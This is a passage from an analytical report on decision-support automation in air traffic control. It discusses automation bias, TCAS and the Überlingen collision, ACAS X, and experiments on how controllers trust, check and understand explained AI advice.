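The percentages are invented, but they show how an aid can produce Metzger and Parasuraman's result and still be worth having. With the 90 percent aid, the controller is six times as likely to miss an unflagged conflict as someone working alone, but misses fewer conflicts overall. Raising the share of flagged conflicts from 90 to 95 percent brings no benefit because the controller searches less and misses more of the unflagged conflicts. At 99 percent, the aid more than halves the number of missed conflicts even though the controller has stopped searching.

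A mediocre aid is dangerous when the controller treats it as an excellent one. If the controller missed 60 percent of the conflicts that the 90 percent aid failed to flag, the total missed would rise to 69, which is worse than having no aid. At 41 percent, the total would be the same as with no aid.

Fatigue makes the comparison more favorable to the aid. Scientific American says a heavy workload raises the risk that a controller will fail to anticipate events, and suggests that AI could catch what tired controllers overlook. If fatigue doubled the share of conflicts missed without an aid to 10 percent, controllers would miss 100, compared with 69 for even the mediocre combination. The House Democrats were right that overworked people are more likely to rely too much on software, but they also gain more from it. The experiment with students suggests that tired and busy people are also worse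 at catching a program's failures, so the FAA could not count on the full benefit.

More traffic or bad advice could also cancel the gain. If the FAA used the 95 percent aid to justify enough extra flights to double the number of conflicts, controllers would miss 79 instead of 50. The table covers only detection, but a program that also recommended maneuvers could create new conflicts. The 99 percent aid prevents about 30 misses per 1,000 conflicts, so it would lose its advantage if controllers accepted 30 harmful maneuvers in that many conflicts.

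### Keeping the skill to take over

Controllers need manual skill most when the software fails completely. The Australian team's second study, *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024), measured how well people could spot conflicts by hand and then had them supervise a program that sometimes failed. Those with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately, though much of the variation between people had other causes. The study is good evidence that skill helps in a failure. Because it compared people rather than training them, it is only indirect evidence that practice would protect a controller who has used a program for years.

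The controllers' federation, IFATCA, recommends practice anyway. Its policy is that controllers should take a refresher course at least once a year, with simulations that maintain all the skills they currently need, and receive training before any new equipment comes into use. It also wants controllers to learn how to recognize and correct an AI system's mistakes. The federation offers no measurements to show that a yearly course is enough. It concedes that some lost skills may not matter, as with those that radar made unnecessary, but says it is hard to predict which.

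Working without the aid in real traffic would give controllers more practice, but passengers would bear some of the risk. In the table, switching off the 90 percent aid raises missed conflicts from 39 to 50. The FAA could reduce this risk by having controllers practice in simulators or during quiet periods, although quiet traffic gives little practice with the difficult situations in which a failure would matter most.

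Practice is also the wrong remedy for complacency. The controllers who missed a conflict in 2005 were already skilled, and more drills would not necessarily have made them look. Simulated failures of the aid are more promising because they show controllers what its mistakes look like and give them a reason to keep searching. But controllers who know that a session will include failures may be unusually watchful, so good results in training might not carry over to an ordinary shift.

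IFATCA also proposes that services that let skills decline should, when the system fails, reduce traffic to a level that controllers can still handle. This could work well because conflicts fall faster than traffic. Thirty aircraft form 435 pairs, but fifteen form only 105. Even if controllers had become twice as likely to miss a conflict, halving the traffic would cut the number they missed by about half, provided that conflicts fell in proportion to the number of pairs. But a ground stop like the one in November 2026 doesn't reduce the number of aircraft already in the air, which controllers have to handle in the first few minutes after a failure.

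### Keeping the person's judgment in the decision

Designers can also keep people involved by automating less. The students who judged highlighted pairs themselves recovered faster from failures than those whose program resolved conflicts. They also intervened unnecessarily more often and tended to report a higher workload, although the workload difference could have been due to chance. The FAA's conflict probe already divides the work similarly. The Australian result is a reason to keep that division where controllers may have to take over quickly.

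Showing how confident the software is would let people save their checking for doubtful cases. The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. If the students' trust did reflect an ability to predict the program's behavior, a confidence display might help by making mistakes more predictable. But the display would have to be accurate, meaning that about one in ten of the recommendations marked 90 percent certain should turn out wrong. If the software were equally confident about its good and bad advice, the display would give people another reason to accept both.

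A confidence score attached to a recommendation also does not help controllers find a conflict that the software has missed. To help with that, the display would have to mark aircraft whose paths the software cannot predict well, such as those near a thunderstorm, so that controllers could search that part of the screen themselves. This would help only if few aircraft were marked, because a screen full of warnings would not show controllers where to look.

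Asking for the person's own judgment first would address automation bias more directly, because people cannot copy an answer they have not yet seen. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, cite research that attributes inappropriate reliance partly to software that presents a finished recommendation and ignores the rest of the decision. They studied an alternative, continuous support throughout the decision, with 32 professional pilots handling diversions to other airports. Diverting a flight is more like planning traffic than resolving a conflict two minutes away, so their approach may suit traffic managers better than controllers.

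Controllers would often not have time to enter a solution before seeing the computer's. In the FAA's 1992 test, they took about 18 seconds on average just to judge a simple suggestion. A computer could instead check the controller's decision, as it does with the trial plans that en route controllers use. IFATCA notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants some AI systems to be able to detect a user's poor decision in an emergency and warn of it. Controllers would then stay in practice and still have help with mistakes. However, controllers who came to expect a warning about every bad decision might take less care.

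Traffic managers using SMART usually have more time. On a sample of flights, the FAA could ask them to record the route they would choose before showing them the software's recommendation. It could then measure how often they changed their minds and whether the change was an improvement, neither of which is measured by the 86 percent acceptance rate around Atlanta. The managers would also keep planning routes themselves and learn from the results where their judgment was better than the software's.

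## Collision avoidance in the cockpit: advice that is obeyed without checking

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a computer whose commands pilots must normally obey at once, even if a controller has just told them to do something else. Pilots have no time to check these commands, and a wrong one could kill them and their passengers. TCAS is therefore the hardest case for the view that people cannot trust advice they cannot check.

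### How TCAS chooses a maneuver

TCAS works independently of controllers and their radar. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically and usually include their altitude. From the replies, TCAS calculates how far away each aircraft is and how quickly it is getting closer:

*time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed*

Two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 16 miles a minute will meet in 37.5 seconds. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is a command in practice despite its name.

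According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the software chooses a command by predicting what would happen if the pilot started to climb or descend after five seconds, and picking the direction that leaves more room. It then picks the gentlest climb or descent that leaves enough room, and never commands a turn.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the first to select a climb sends a message that restricts the other to a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its selection.

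In *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), the FAA tells pilots to follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. They may disregard it only if the maneuver would be unsafe or they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. A crew that doesn't respond takes responsibility for avoiding a collision. Controllers who know about a command may not contradict it, and they are not responsible for separating that aircraft until the maneuver is over and normal control has resumed. The controllers' federation wants a similar shift of responsibility when controllers follow automated advice.

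### From repeated collisions to a legal requirement

Work on collision avoidance began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. By the early 1970s, manufacturers had systems that worked in staged tests. The FAA and the airlines rejected them because crews would have stopped believing the alarms after getting so many unnecessary ones in busy airspace. A collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978, and another over Cerritos, California, killed 82 in 1986. Congress then made TCAS compulsory. Airliners with more than 30 seats had to carry it by the end of 1993, two years later than the FAA first planned.

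Piedmont Airlines began testing a TCAS prototype on scheduled flights in 1982, with the display hidden from the pilots while observers judged its advice. In 1987, it let pilots see the display and act on it. United and Northwest then flew with improved units. These trials totaled about 6,600 flight hours. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate of mid-air collisions at one in 100 million flight hours, so trials of this size could reveal nuisance alerts but not how many collisions TCAS would prevent. To estimate that number, the developers relied on millions of computer simulations.

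The simulations and studies underestimated how much the commands would interfere with other traffic. Based on radar data, the FAA had expected 90 percent of commands to require a height change of less than 300 feet, but in service pilots often climbed or descended much further. Controllers saw aircraft leave their assigned altitudes without warning, sometimes toward a third aircraft, while pilots used busy radio channels to explain. Pilots also received nuisance alerts at low altitude and when they were about to level off. Some tried to check commands by looking for the other aircraft, which made the advice less safe because they ignored it or responded late when they could not see that aircraft or mistook another for it.

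The FAA collected reports from pilots and controllers, compared them with radar data, and reviewed the results with both groups' unions. Manufacturers then released new versions of the software in 1993 and 1999 to reduce the number of alerts and the size of the maneuvers.

### Two orders over Lake Constance

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both aircraft had TCAS. One controller in Zurich was handling both while a colleague rested, a practice that managers at the Swiss control service had tolerated for years. The following sequence comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

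| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot started down. At the same moment, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot and began to descend. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the command to climb. The instructor, who was in charge, replied that the controller was guiding them down. |
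| 29 | The controller repeated the order to descend, and the instructor acknowledged it. |
| 22 | TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew told the controller about their descent. |
| 8 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. |

All 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died.

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both descended. They could have avoided each other if both crews had relied on the same source. If both had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If neither had had TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing, which had no order from the controller, would probably have stayed level.

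The Tupolev's crew could not have worked out the right choice by looking at the Boeing, because that choice depended on what the Boeing's crew would do next. The Tupolev's TCAS had coordinated with the Boeing's, but the controller did not know about either command. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was ahead to their right, when it was coming from their left. The FAA acknowledged in 2011 that most controllers still learned of a TCAS command only if a pilot reported it.

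The circumstances help explain the crew's decision. They had already begun to follow the controller's order when TCAS contradicted it, and the copilot who questioned the descent had no official role on the flight. The pilots had all trained on TCAS within the previous two years, but the BFU found that the rules published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory.

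The danger was already known from a near miss in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people passed within a few meters of each other after one crew initially followed a controller instead of TCAS, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*.

The FAA's guidance is now much clearer and forbids pilots from maneuvering against a TCAS command. The FAA says ICAO's documents contain similar guidance, although procedures still differ somewhat between countries. The European Union adopted common operating procedures in 2011.

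The software changed too. At Überlingen, TCAS kept commanding the Boeing to descend even though the Tupolev was also descending. Kochenderfer and colleagues conclude that reversing the Boeing's command to a climb would have prevented the collision. Regulators and industry completed the standards for TCAS version 7.1 in 2008. This version can detect when two aircraft are descending or climbing together and reverse a command. Some pilots had misinterpreted a spoken instruction to adjust vertical speed, which the new version replaced with "level off."

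The improvement spread slowly. The airliner in the January 2025 collision near Reagan National still had Version 7.0, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-26-02*. The older software did not affect the outcome, because TCAS gives no commands so close to the ground.

Überlingen therefore shows the danger of leaving pilots to decide during an emergency whether to obey a person or a machine. A right to refuse usually protects against bad advice, but when two computers have coordinated their commands, one crew's refusal can make the other crew's good advice dangerous.

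### ACAS X, a table calculated in advance

TCAS relies on a large set of rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, a computer works out the best command for each possible situation before the aircraft flies and stores the answers in a table. The system on board checks this table once a second.

The method treats an encounter as a chain of uncertain steps. Each situation, or state, includes the positions and speeds of both aircraft. For each possible command, including none, a statistical model gives the chances of what the state will be a second later. The designers assign a very high cost to a near collision, a small cost to any command, and extra costs to reversing or strengthening one. The computer then finds the lowest expected cost, *J*, for each state *s*:

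*J(s) = the minimum, over commands a, of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]*

Here *c* is the immediate cost of the command, and *P* is the probability of moving to the next state *s′*.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and a command carries a penalty of 10. One step before two aircraft meet, the chance of a near collision is 10 percent with no action and 1 percent with a climb. The expected penalty is 100 for doing nothing and 20 for climbing (10 for the remaining risk and 10 for the command), so the table records "climb" and a penalty of 20 for that state. If the risk of doing nothing were only 0.5 percent, its expected penalty would be 5, less than the penalty for issuing any command, so the table would record "no command." The computer fills in the table backward from the last moment, using the penalties at each moment to work out those for the moment before.

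These numbers are invented, and the real problem may need as many as 10 million states. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that a desktop computer could still solve it in about 10 minutes, producing a table of about 300 megabytes. The method also yielded a tactic that surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, waiting briefly to see which one ends up higher can be better than issuing a command that may soon need reversing.

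Specialists can test a fixed table at length before anyone relies on it, even though no pilot could check its millions of entries. The developers replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters. Because near collisions are rare, they also generated artificial encounters from statistical models of real traffic. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) list models based on from 1,683 to 427,367 recorded encounters. Other tests added mistakes by pilots and controllers, or used unlikely situations that were especially hard to resolve. Testing eventually reached billions of simulated flight hours, according to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*.

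Simulation can still miss a rare fault because it samples only some of the possible paths. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses a formal method that calculates the probability of an outcome from every path a mathematical model allows. The result depends on the model's assumptions. If the model assumes that pilots obey the system's advice, for example, the calculation cannot show what happens when one doesn't.

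In the 2012 simulations, for every 1,000 near collisions that would have occurred without any system, about 90 remained with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X. Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated that ACAS X reduced risk by 47 percent and alerts by 40 percent compared with TCAS. ACAS X did worse when aircraft approached parallel runways, where it issued over a third more alerts than TCAS, because the developers had not included these approaches in the model. The figures come from the system's own developers and an early version of the software, but the parallel-runway result shows that an optimized table can be unsuitable for situations its designers left out.

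The FAA has approved standards for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, and FlightGlobal reports that US and European regulators permit its use. Airlines don't have to install it. In early 2026 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* describes a proposal for a committee to work out such a requirement. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in principle on November 17 to require equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions, but that Congress still had to approve the requirement.

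The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, refused to support the House bill in March because it did not go far enough. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reports that the union wanted airliners to have a comprehensive system for traffic alerts and collision avoidance. Its members already have to obey such a system and were asking for a better one.

### Why pilots can reasonably obey

Pilots obey TCAS even though its commands are usually unnecessary. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that most US resolution advisories over several years came during normal, safe operations. About half involved aircraft that were intentionally flying 500 feet apart vertically while their pilots kept each other in sight.

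Obeying is still sensible because following a needless command usually does little harm. The FAA says a maneuver should normally take an aircraft no more than 300 to 500 feet from its assigned height. If only one command in 1,000 prevented a collision, pilots who obeyed all 1,000 would make 999 unnecessary maneuvers and save everyone on two aircraft. Some maneuvers create new dangers, but the FAA estimated in its safety studies that, even counting those, TCAS would cut near collisions by more than 90%.

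The short time available strengthens the case for obeying without checking. At Überlingen, 36 seconds passed between the first commands and the collision. Controllers in the FAA's 1992 test needed about half that long just to judge a simple suggestion. A prediction for the next half minute is also more reliable than one for the next ten minutes, because pilots and weather have less time to change the situation.

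Designers also turn off the commands at low altitude, where they would be less suitable. Caleb Wagner (2026), who led the NTSB's airplane systems group, told its board that TCAS gives no resolution advisories below 1,100 feet when an aircraft is climbing or 900 feet when it is descending. The limits reduce nuisance alerts, but they meant that the airliner near Reagan National received only a traffic advisory, about 20 seconds before the collision. In simulations of ACAS Xa, lowering the limits to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent. The NTSB has asked the FAA to study whether it can safely lower the limits.

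Pilots follow collision-avoidance advice less consistently than the rule suggests. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, which promotes newer cockpit equipment, cites an unnamed study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly. It also credits TCAS with preventing a collision between two passenger aircraft over Atlanta in the summer of 2026. A system's advice can evidently be worth following even if some people follow it badly, but testers need to account for those people when they evaluate the system.

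TCAS weakens the fifth premise of the argument about unchecked advice, that a proven record is hard to build for rare dangers. It does not refute the whole argument, because the third premise accepts such a record in place of a check. Developers built much of TCAS's record from simulated encounters, then corrected it with reports and radar data from real flights. Both were needed because the early studies had underestimated the disruption to controllers, and the software in use in 2002 still could not handle the situation at Überlingen.

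### Which conditions hold on the ground

| Condition | TCAS | Routine separation | Route planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Prevent an imminent collision | Keep aircraft apart while also handling delays, weather and pilots' requests | Balance traffic, weather, delays and fuel |
| Short horizon | Less than a minute | Usually several minutes | Up to several hours |
| Few commands | Climb, descend or limit vertical speed | Many headings, heights and speeds | Very many routes and departure times |
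| Extensive testing | Decades of simulation and service | Feasible for pairs of aircraft, harder for busy sectors | Feasible by comparing forecasts with results |
| Clear priority | TCAS overrides the controller | The controller decides | Facilities and airlines can refuse |
| Cheap false commands | Usually | Only if other traffic leaves room | Usually, if planners can correct them in time |

A program for routine separation would meet few of these conditions today. The FAA could write a rule giving the program's advice priority, but that would not make the advice good. Testing the program would be harder than testing TCAS because moving one aircraft can affect many others, and the simulation would have to include the controllers and pilots who respond to each change.

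Such a program would also have to meet a higher standard than TCAS. Preventing nine out of ten near collisions is excellent for a system that acts only after other protections have failed. Controllers prevent nearly all conflicts from getting that far. If a program replaced their judgment in routine separation and let through even a small share of the conflicts they now resolve, it could make flying more dangerous. The FAA therefore insists that air traffic control procedures be safe without TCAS.

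A more limited tool could come closer to meeting the conditions. It might suggest only that one aircraft stop its climb or descent, and only when two aircraft are a few minutes from losing separation. Designers could test it on millions of encounters, and the controller would usually lose little by following a needless suggestion. But the tool would have to stop making suggestions before TCAS starts instructing the pilots. Otherwise a controller might pass on a computer's advice to descend just as TCAS tells the pilot to climb, which would repeat the conflicting instructions at Überlingen.

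Route planning meets the testing condition better than it meets the conditions of a narrow task and a small set of commands. People also have less reason to obey a route plan without checking it, because they are rarely as short of time as pilots avoiding a collision. One facility's refusal could still spoil a plan that depends on everyone following it, but the planners would normally have time to calculate a new one.

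## Whether explanations and familiar solutions make advice easier to check

Pilots can obey TCAS without checking it, partly because it gives a few simple commands for one kind of emergency. Advice on routine separation would vary far more, so researchers have tried to make it quicker to check. A program can show why it chose an action and what it predicts will happen next, or it can solve problems the way the controller would.

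Suppose again that a program advises an aircraft to climb to 35,000 feet although a third aircraft is about to descend through that height. A display of reasons could mark every aircraft that affected the choice. If the third aircraft is unmarked, the controller can see that the program left it out. A display of predicted results could draw each aircraft's path for the next few minutes. A controller who had just approved the descent could notice that the display showed the third aircraft staying level. With either display, the controller still has to spot the error but has a better idea of where to look.

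A familiar solution also saves time, because controllers can quickly recognize advice that matches what they would have done and spend longer on advice that surprises them. Researchers call this match between how the program and the person solve problems "strategic conformance." It offers little protection against shared mistakes, because a controller who had forgotten the third aircraft might have chosen the same climb.

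### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, reported an experiment in which controllers saw their own earlier solutions disguised as a computer's. Westin (2017) gives a fuller account in *Strategic Conformance*. The participants were 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of two and a half years of experience. Three were trainees near the end of their training.

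The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenarios. About three weeks later, the researchers showed them the same traffic, rotated and with the exit points renamed, and added a "computer" that offered a solution. Half of the solutions were the controller's own from the first session. The other half came from a colleague who had resolved the same conflict in a different but workable way. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each solution, and afterwards they said they had not recognized their own.

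They accepted 75.0 percent of their own solutions and 56.6 percent of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. But they still rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions. The project's web page, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives the number as 61.

All of these solutions would have worked, and the researchers had told the controllers so. The experiment therefore shows that familiarity made controllers less likely to reject good advice, but it did not test whether familiarity would help them catch bad advice. The traffic was also simpler than real traffic, with every aircraft at the same altitude and no radio calls.

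Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0 percent in light traffic. Westin suspected that controllers short of time had not fully evaluated the advice, so they may have accepted more of it when it was harder to check.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for reasons people would reject their own solutions. They gave 14 Swedish participants the same right-angle conflict four times. Most had a consistent general strategy. Seven always sent the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did each twice. But they varied in which aircraft they moved and which way they turned it. A program could therefore copy a controller's general strategy and still suggest a turn that the controller disliked on that occasion.

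The researchers also tested whether controllers were biased against computers. They told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The five accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so the label made no visible difference to acceptance. In a questionnaire, they rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer, although the two sets were identical. Two participants also admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, which a count of acceptances would not show.

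The other nine participants were trainees. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

### The MAHALO trials

The European research project MAHALO tested familiarity and explanation together, with more experienced controllers. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They discarded two controllers' results because of faulty data.

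Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a program that handled routine traffic and suggested how to resolve conflicts. Some suggestions followed the individual controller's habits, some followed those of the group, and some came from a program that used fixed criteria, rather than either set of habits, to search for the best solution. The amount of explanation also varied. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest level added text that included the planned distance between the two aircraft as they passed.

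The researchers used two conflicts at each site and asked the controllers how strongly they agreed with each suggestion.

| Site and conflict | Suggestions with higher agreement | Suggestions with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimized | Personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimized | Group |
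| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group | Optimized |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalization makes advice more acceptable, but their results support this in Sweden and not in Italy. Italian controllers preferred the optimized advice in one conflict and had no overall preference in the other. The personal advice may not have closely matched what each controller would have done. Each controller had solved each conflict only six times, too few to train a reliable personal model, so the researchers based the advice on patterns in those solutions, and most controllers had not been very consistent.

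More explanation did not raise agreement or acceptance overall, and the results leaned slightly the other way. This is probably because the explanations revealed how far apart the advice aimed to keep aircraft, which controllers could disagree with. The optimized advice aimed for 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers who usually left a similar gap tended to respond well to it. Those who preferred a different gap tended to change the advice more as the explanation became fuller. The groups in this comparison had only seven or nine people each, and the researchers ran many tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

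If the pattern is real, it is encouraging, because an explanation that leads people to reject advice they have grounds to dislike is useful, even though it makes the tool look less popular. But the disagreements were about how much room to leave beyond the 5-mile minimum. The trials did not test whether people would notice a suggestion that would bring two aircraft too close together.

### Watching two British agents at work

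Project Bluebird's researchers found that British controllers trust a tool in some situations and doubt it in others. The project later built two experimental agents that control simulated traffic by themselves. One, Hawk, follows rules based on interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, generates plans for all the aircraft together, then repeatedly adjusts them to look for safer and more efficient ones.

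In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to watch the agents and think aloud. The screen marked the "relevant aircraft," meaning those that limited what the agent could safely do with a chosen flight. For Falcon, it also showed the planned paths. Hawk plans only its next instruction, so controllers had to work out its intentions from a list of its past instructions.

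The controllers found faults this way. In one case, Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers saw that the speed difference was 12 knots, "which is basically nothing." At that rate, the faster aircraft would need five minutes to gain one nautical mile. From the display, they could tell that Hawk was too cautious and why. In another case, they could see that Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own route, but they could not tell why.

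Falcon's complete plans contained more to judge and took more effort to understand. One person called the display "a lot to interpret." Even an accurate explanation of a large plan could take more time to read than the controller has.

The controllers' trust also depended on whether the agents met professional standards. The controllers grew more negative when an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency does not guarantee trust but helps people decide whether trust is deserved. Their findings are preliminary. They did not count how many of the agents' mistakes the controllers missed, and people watching a simulation have more attention to spare than people running a sector.

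### An examination for agents

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) judged AI agents by the professional standards of the five-month basic course that NATS gives to new controllers. They recreated the course's exercises in a simulator, including about 30 for practice and a hidden set for the final examination. Instructors watched each agent for three half-hour runs and graded its safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighboring sectors. A separate assessor then read their reports and decided whether each skill was satisfactory. The test left out radio communication and human factors such as resilience after mistakes.

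The researchers tested whether instructors could grade software consistently by having at least seven of them score each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by software agents. The instructors' scores agreed moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees.

In January 2025, assessors rated Hawk unsatisfactory in all four skills and Falcon satisfactory only in coordination. The developers revised Hawk to detect conflicts sooner and move aircraft into position earlier. In August, Hawk passed in every skill except safety. The assessors seem to have used the same three exercises both times, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other traffic.

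Both agents failed on safety, although neither let any aircraft come too close. British trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. For example, a controller might stop a climb 1,000 feet below crossing traffic until the two aircraft have passed. An agent might instead clear the aircraft to climb all the way and plan to turn it later, but the two aircraft could come too close if the radio failed or the pilot was slow to respond. The assessors criticized Hawk for one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in this sense.

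This standard also makes advice easier to check. A controller who receives fail-safe advice only has to check that the current instruction is safe. If the advice depends on a later turn, the controller must also check that turn, remember it and make sure it happens. Designers could therefore shorten the check by restricting what a program may recommend, without adding anything to the screen, but some routes would be less direct and some climbs would be delayed.

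### How a planning program can record its reasons

Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, keeps a record of its decisions as it makes them. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, designed it for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS routes with parallel lanes beside them. It works roughly as follows:

1. It simulates up to an hour of traffic, with variations in wind and pilots' response times, and tests what would happen if radio contact failed for 15 minutes.
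2. It takes the earliest predicted conflict and classifies it by whether the aircraft are climbing or descending, how their paths meet and which one is faster.
3. It traces the conflict back to the planned instruction that causes it.
4. It tries standard solutions in a fixed order, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or having one descend, and simulates all the traffic again after each attempt.
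5. It accepts the first plan that keeps every aircraft apart. If it finds none within its search limit, it alerts a controller and moves the two aircraft to unoccupied heights.

Each planned instruction has three parts:

*planned action = (trigger, action, completion)*

For example, the trigger might be that two aircraft have passed each other, the action might be an instruction to rejoin the route, and the completion might be the aircraft's return to that route. Anyone who asks why Mallard moved an aircraft can look up the conflict, its class, the solutions Mallard tried and the condition that triggered the instruction.

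The record is reliable as an explanation because Mallard uses these same steps to decide. Software that writes an explanation afterwards could produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns the simulator these agents use, therefore requires agents to explain their plans accurately. It suggests stating the smallest change in conditions that would have led to a different decision, a method that would work for different kinds of agent. A controller might learn that the program would have allowed a climb if the other aircraft had been two miles farther away. If the controller knows that aircraft is in fact farther away, the program has bad data.

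An accurate record can still describe a bad decision, for example if Mallard's simulation used the wrong wind. To catch this error, the controller would need to see the wind the simulation assumed, or compare the predicted paths with what the aircraft are doing.

Kent and colleagues also think the full record would be too much to read during live traffic. They propose using it in training and reviews, while the working display would show the planned paths, the next instructions and any conflicts. Controllers could still ask for the reasons, but they would probably check the predicted result first and look at the reasons only if something seemed odd. Controllers who walked through examples said Mallard's logic broadly resembled their own, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the displays help anyone find a mistake.

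### Explaining a program that learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results and penalizing bad ones over many attempts. Nobody writes the rules the program ends up following, so researchers have to add an explanation.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, tried this on a very simple task. One aircraft had to cross a square 40 nautical miles wide without entering a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step the program could turn it 5 degrees left or right, or keep it straight. A neural network estimated the total future reward, *Q*, from each choice, and the program took the choice with the highest *Q*.

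To explain a choice, the researchers calculated how much the highest score would change with a small change in each input, such as the aircraft's position or heading:

*importance of an input = ∂Q_max / ∂s*

Here *s* is the input and *Q_max* is the highest score. Bars showed the results. Near the no-fly zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates were the tallest, and closer to the exit, the bar for the target grew.

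This is weak evidence about what the program had learned, although it looks like what a sensible pilot would pay attention to. As the researchers describe the task, the no-fly zone never moved, so the program had no chance to learn what a change in the zone's position would mean. The bars also don't show whether a turn is correct, because a program could be highly sensitive to the zone's position and still turn toward it. No controllers took part, and real sectors contain many aircraft that affect one another.

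Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, built the explanation into the program instead. Their system learns one score for safety and another for progress toward the destination. If it preferred a direct route to a detour, a single combined score would show a controller only that the direct route scored higher. With separate scores, the controller could see that the direct route scored slightly worse on safety and much better on progress, and might decide that the trade was a bad one. This is closer to a reason that someone could dispute, but separating the scores doesn't correct the safety score if it is wrong.

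### Liking an explanation and judging advice correctly

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* uses "misuse" to mean accepting advice when it is wrong and "disuse" to mean rejecting it when it is right. An explanation makes checking more accurate only if it reduces the total number of these mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 90 good suggestions and 10 bad ones, the acceptance rate alone would not show whether an explanation had done this.

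| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 66 |
| Explanation that persuades | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 87 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 82 |

Users accept advice most often when it comes with the persuasive explanation, but they also accept six times as much bad advice as they do with the explanation that exposes errors. A researcher who measured only acceptance, trust or satisfaction would wrongly choose the persuasive explanation.

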